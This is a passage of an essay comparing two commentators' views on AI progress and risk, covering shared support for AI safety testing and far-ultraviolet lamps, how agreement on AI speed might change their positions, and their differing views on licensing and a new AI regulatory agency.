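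The two sides agree on a good deal in practice, including the need for better safety tests for AI. Crawford compares METR to Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers spent years devising standards for electrical equipment and helped make fires much rarer. Both sides also favour far-ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. Collier's friends want them as a defence against engineered pandemics, while Crawford looks forward to the end of ordinary respiratory disease. Collier and Crawford also agree that progress has made human life vastly better and that its risks are real.

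### If they agreed about speed

If Crawford and Collier both became convinced that AI would bring growth of 20 percent a year within two decades, Crawford would lose most of his reason to fear stagnation, though he could still fear that a frightened public would stop the growth. Their temperaments might also move closer. Collier points out that people from the 1880s to the 1930s, when technology was changing lives faster than ever, were often afraid of it, and she thinks the optimism of the 1950s came from stability. Some of what looks like a cheerful temperament may come from growing up with growth of 2 percent.

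Even if the two sides agreed about speed, they could still disagree about what goals an AI will develop and whether a long argument about those goals deserves any trust. Cowen's horizon wouldn't change either, because it depends on war. Attitudes to risk would matter more, because in Jones's model the acceptable level of risk varies most with those attitudes when growth is fastest.

They would also still disagree about government. Crawford wants companies to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, but he opposes any new agency with the power to approve AI systems, and any licensing of chips or training runs. Collier has no fixed position on such measures and thinks a competent regulator can be good for an industry, as in aviation. She also calls the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake that grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons. Two people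 could agree on how fast AI is coming and how dangerous it is, and still disagree about whether a new agency would help the industry or overregulate it.
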